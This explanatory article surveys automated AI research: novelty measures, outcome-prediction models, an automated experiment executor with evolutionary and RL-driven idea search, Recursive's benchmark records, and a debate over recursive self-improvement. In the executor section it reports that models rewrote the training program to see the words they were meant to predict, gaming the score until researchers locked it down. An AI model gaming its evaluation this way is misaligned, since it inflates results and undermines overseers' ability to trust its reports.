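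Jevin West, a data scientist at the University of Washington, told *Science* that novelty is best judged after years of citations. *HindSight* (2026) uses a quicker test, checking whether AI ideas resemble papers that came out later. Among 200 ideas, those that an LLM judge rated more novel were less likely to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers that built on the same earlier work. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's leading research keywords, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. Both measures favour ideas that other researchers were already likely to pursue. *HindSight* gives an idea no credit if nobody publishes anything like it, even if it would have worked.

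## Building systems that test their own research ideas

In Si's second study of AI and human ideas, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Si has since worked on two faster ways to evaluate an idea. A model can predict the result from the written proposal, or software can run the experiment.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for reaching the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, with both ideas in a pair coming from the same paper because different papers often test methods under different conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks.

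Their system searches for related papers, summarises them and passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 that the team fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than GPT-4.1's training data, so the result couldn't have been in that data. The system picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When the team trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. The more accurate version doesn't explain its choices, so a researcher can use it to rank ideas but not to improve them.

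The team then asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five researchers on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have got 27 right. The system beat the best individuals by only two pairs, so the test is better evidence that experts find this task hard than that the system is better than all of them.

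The new method usually wins in a published paper, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with accuracy on pairs where it lost, and found the two were similar. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them, though the system did slightly favour longer and more complicated ideas.

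They also tried the system on unpublished projects from Si's human study, asking it to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. It got 21 of 33 right. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took the approach further, with small fine-tuned models that compared ideas as well as the leading models or better. Its experiments don't establish how much this helps someone choose which ideas to pursue. A predictor also learns from past results, so it may be least reliable on ideas unlike any before them, and a person or an automated system still has to test those by experiment.

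### The automated executor

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automated executor for *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The software turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. Zitong Yang, who shared first authorship with Si, made the work a chapter of a Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), which thanks Si "for guiding me to the world of automating AI research".

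The executor has three parts:

1. The implementer asks an LLM for ten versions of the code changes that an idea needs. If a change doesn't fit into the existing program, the LLM sees the error message and can revise its code up to twice. The implementer passes on the first version that fits. It doesn't check whether the code does what the idea describes.
2. The scheduler looks for new programs at regular intervals, works out what hardware each one needs and prepares the job.
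3. The worker runs the experiment on graphics processors (GPUs) and uploads the score and a full log. If the code crashes, the worker stops and the idea gets no valid result.

The team gave the system two research problems. One, the pre-training task, uses the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The team gave each experiment 25 minutes and scored it by the loss it reached. They measured the time to 3.28 only for the best solution.

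The post-training task takes a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on general text and trains it further to solve maths problems. The baseline is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to give answers like the ones that beat the group's average. The LLM proposing ideas had to find a better training method within a fixed time. The score was the highest accuracy the model reached on a set of validation problems during training.

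A system that works towards a score can also cheat. During early development, models several times changed the pre-training program so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the evaluation settings and made the program predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For post-training, they put the scoring code in a separate file that the executor couldn't read or change.

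Before starting the search, Si and colleagues had several LLMs propose 50 ideas each. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on post-training and 90% on pre-training. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the figures were 42% and 78%. A failed run may therefore reflect the coding ability of the model that implemented the idea more than the quality of the idea.

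### What the search found

The team used evolutionary search, which keeps the ideas that score well and generates variants and new alternatives. The ideas in the first round were all new. In later rounds, the team produced variants by giving the LLM earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and prompting it to combine their strengths. For new alternatives, they gave it a random sample of earlier ideas and prompted it to propose something completely different. They started with equal numbers of both kinds of request, then increased the share of variants. The search lasted ten rounds, each with 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training.

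| | Baseline | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a student in a Stanford graduate course that had assigned the same problem. The search's lead of 0.6 points is small, and some of it may be luck, since the search chose the best of 500 ideas by the same accuracy score that the team reported. The improvement over the baseline is far too large for that kind of luck to explain.

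Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning method in the second round after the initial batch. GRPO normally corrects and limits its updates when the model being trained has drifted from the version that wrote the answers. Sonnet found that training went better here without the correction or the limit, and then tuned the settings. On pre-training, Claude 4.5 Opus got the best result by combining several changes to the model's design with better settings and averaging saved copies of the model. Training still took more than nine times as long as the human record, which dozens of people had been improving since 2024.

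Learning from earlier results helped. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, three rounds of search did better than taking the best of 240 independent ideas. But only Opus kept finding better solutions as the search went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Some ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no tool for looking up papers. Si and colleagues took this as a sign that such systems could support frontier research. They didn't assess the ideas for novelty, the quality that had impressed reviewers in 2024.

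### Why reinforcement learning raised the average but not the best

Someone looking for a discovery needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, so the best result matters more than the average. GPT-5's pre-training ideas show the difference. Ideas that only adjusted existing settings had an average loss of 3.254, while new algorithms did much worse, averaging 3.894. Yet GPT-5's best result, 3.170, came from a new algorithm, compared with 3.195 for the best adjustment to settings.

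Evolutionary search gives the LLM better material to work from but leaves the model unchanged. Si and colleagues also tried RL, which adjusts the model's parameters towards outputs that earn a higher reward. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas, using the executor's scores as the reward. Ideas whose code failed received a reward of zero. Each round of pre-training ideas required running 128 experiments at once on 1,024 GPUs.

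The average score improved on both tasks. On the post-training task, it rose from 25.3% to 34.3% accuracy over 40 rounds, with failures counted as zero. The best score in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

On pre-training, the model had learned to favor safe ideas. The number of its 128 ideas that were versions of the same two proposals rose from 51 at the start to 119 after 68 rounds. One proposal was to swap one standard method of keeping the numbers inside a network in range for another, and the other was to average saved copies of the network. Both are easy to code and reliably earn a reward. The model also wrote less reasoning before each idea. Ideas with longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

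The reward on this task did little to encourage risky ideas. It was one divided by the loss, so an idea that matched the baseline scored about 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search would have scored 0.318, less than 4% more, while a failed idea scored zero. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. If every working idea had only matched the baseline, raising the share of ideas with working code from 63% to 80% would have produced that entire gain.

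The formula can't be the whole explanation, because the best score also didn't improve on post-training, where an excellent idea earned much more reward than an ordinary one. The team tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first few rounds, and the team stopped the trials early. Si and colleagues suggest that the model may have started with too little variety and that standard RL gives it no incentive to explore.

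### Recursive

Recursive aims to build AI that makes discoveries and keeps improving itself without people directing it. According to The Next Web (2026), GV (Alphabet's venture capital arm) and the investment firm Greycroft led the funding round announced at Recursive's launch, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested.

Si's own description of the role, "founding member," doesn't establish what Si works on there. Stanford still listed Si as a student in July, so Si had probably not finished the PhD when joining, and may have been on leave or doing the PhD alongside the job.

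The company published its first results in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) on 11 June. Its system proposes an idea, codes it, runs the experiment, checks the result for cheating and chance variation, and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. It works on many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. It set records on three benchmarks:

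- On the NanoGPT Speedrun, it cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- On NanoChat Autoresearch, where a small model trains for five minutes on one GPU, it lowered the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. The previous best came from dozens of people working with hundreds of AI agents.
- On SOL-ExecBench, which tests the speed of low-level GPU programs, it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum.

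Recursive's model trained in 77.5 seconds, about 15 times faster than January's 19.7-minute solution, but Recursive's system started from a much faster program. January's search started from a program that took 35.9 minutes, while Recursive's system started from the human record and cut 2.2 seconds from it. Earlier contributors had already made nearly all of the reduction in training time.

The later system had newer models, and differences in computing power could also matter, so these figures don't show how much of the progress came from a better search method. On NanoChat, Recursive's system started from a basic program and reached 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best, but Recursive notes that the underlying models may already have learned many of the community's techniques in training.

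### Later tests by other groups

The January experiments were small, and Si and colleagues warned that their best ideas might not work in larger models or on other data. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide some encouraging evidence in *Auto-Research Arena*. They collected discoveries from searches in which each model trained for ten minutes, used a new search to combine and adapt them, and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the reference program with the same amount of computation. The model was still small and its training run very short by the standards of leading labs.

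The same study compared search methods. A simple method, which tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps, came second with both LLMs tested. An evolutionary method came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth with Claude Opus 5. The evolutionary design of January's search may therefore have mattered less than its access to experimental results.

The early levelling-off now looks less like a fixed limit. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked alone, without internet access, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in almost nine days, compared with a human record of 2,600. Most models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones were better at testing them. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier setup, and dropped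 changes that had stopped helping. None of the models found a fundamentally new method.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding ability. The model being tested decided what to try on eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent did the programming for every model. This avoids a problem in January's work, where good ideas could fail because the executor couldn't code them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard.

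Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was fairly certainly more efficient, but how much more is unclear. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

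Jaffe and Sherburn also had an LLM classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained none either. The stronger models and most experts combined known methods. The tasks may not have needed an invention, or 40 GPU-hours may have been too little to develop one.

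Like Si's, all of these systems depend on a clear score to optimize. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions. Much real research is closer to the version with hidden scoring, because part of the work is deciding what to measure.

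Models have also become better at predicting outcomes. In another part of the study, they predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. They did this without the special training that GPT-4.1 had needed in 2025, though predicting the next step of a project is a different task from comparing two new ideas.

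*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio objects that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, which leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it would mean that AI assistance speeds up research, not that AI can run the research alone.

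### The case for and against self-improving AI

Si's public statements about recursive self-improvement mostly concern whether it can be done. In 2024, Si said that work on self-improving AI had influenced the move into automated research. In the January paper, Si and colleagues wrote that ideas found by automated researchers could improve the leading models themselves, "enabling recursive self-improvement", and then described the limits of their own system. In June 2026, Si posted a list of labs pursuing the goal. Si does not give a detailed position in these statements on whether the benefits of recursive self-improvement justify its risks.

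Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, makes that argument in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He accepts that the risks are "tremendous" but expects superintelligent AI to help cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He also believes that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. He adds that the same methods can make AI safer, and gives the example of Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied prompts to expose a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them.

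In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement,' this physics professor calls* (2026), a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Clune's case for taking part doesn't answer this objection, because even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its builders can still choose whether people approve each major step. January's experiments give a small example of why that approval matters. Models found ways to see the text they were meant to predict, which raised their scores without making the models any better. The researchers noticed and closed the loophole. In a fully autonomous system, another AI would have to catch the mistake before the next version was built on it.

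Clune writes that Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment, and will expand that work as needed when its technology becomes more powerful. The essay doesn't specify which decisions people will still control, or what evidence would lead the company to stop.
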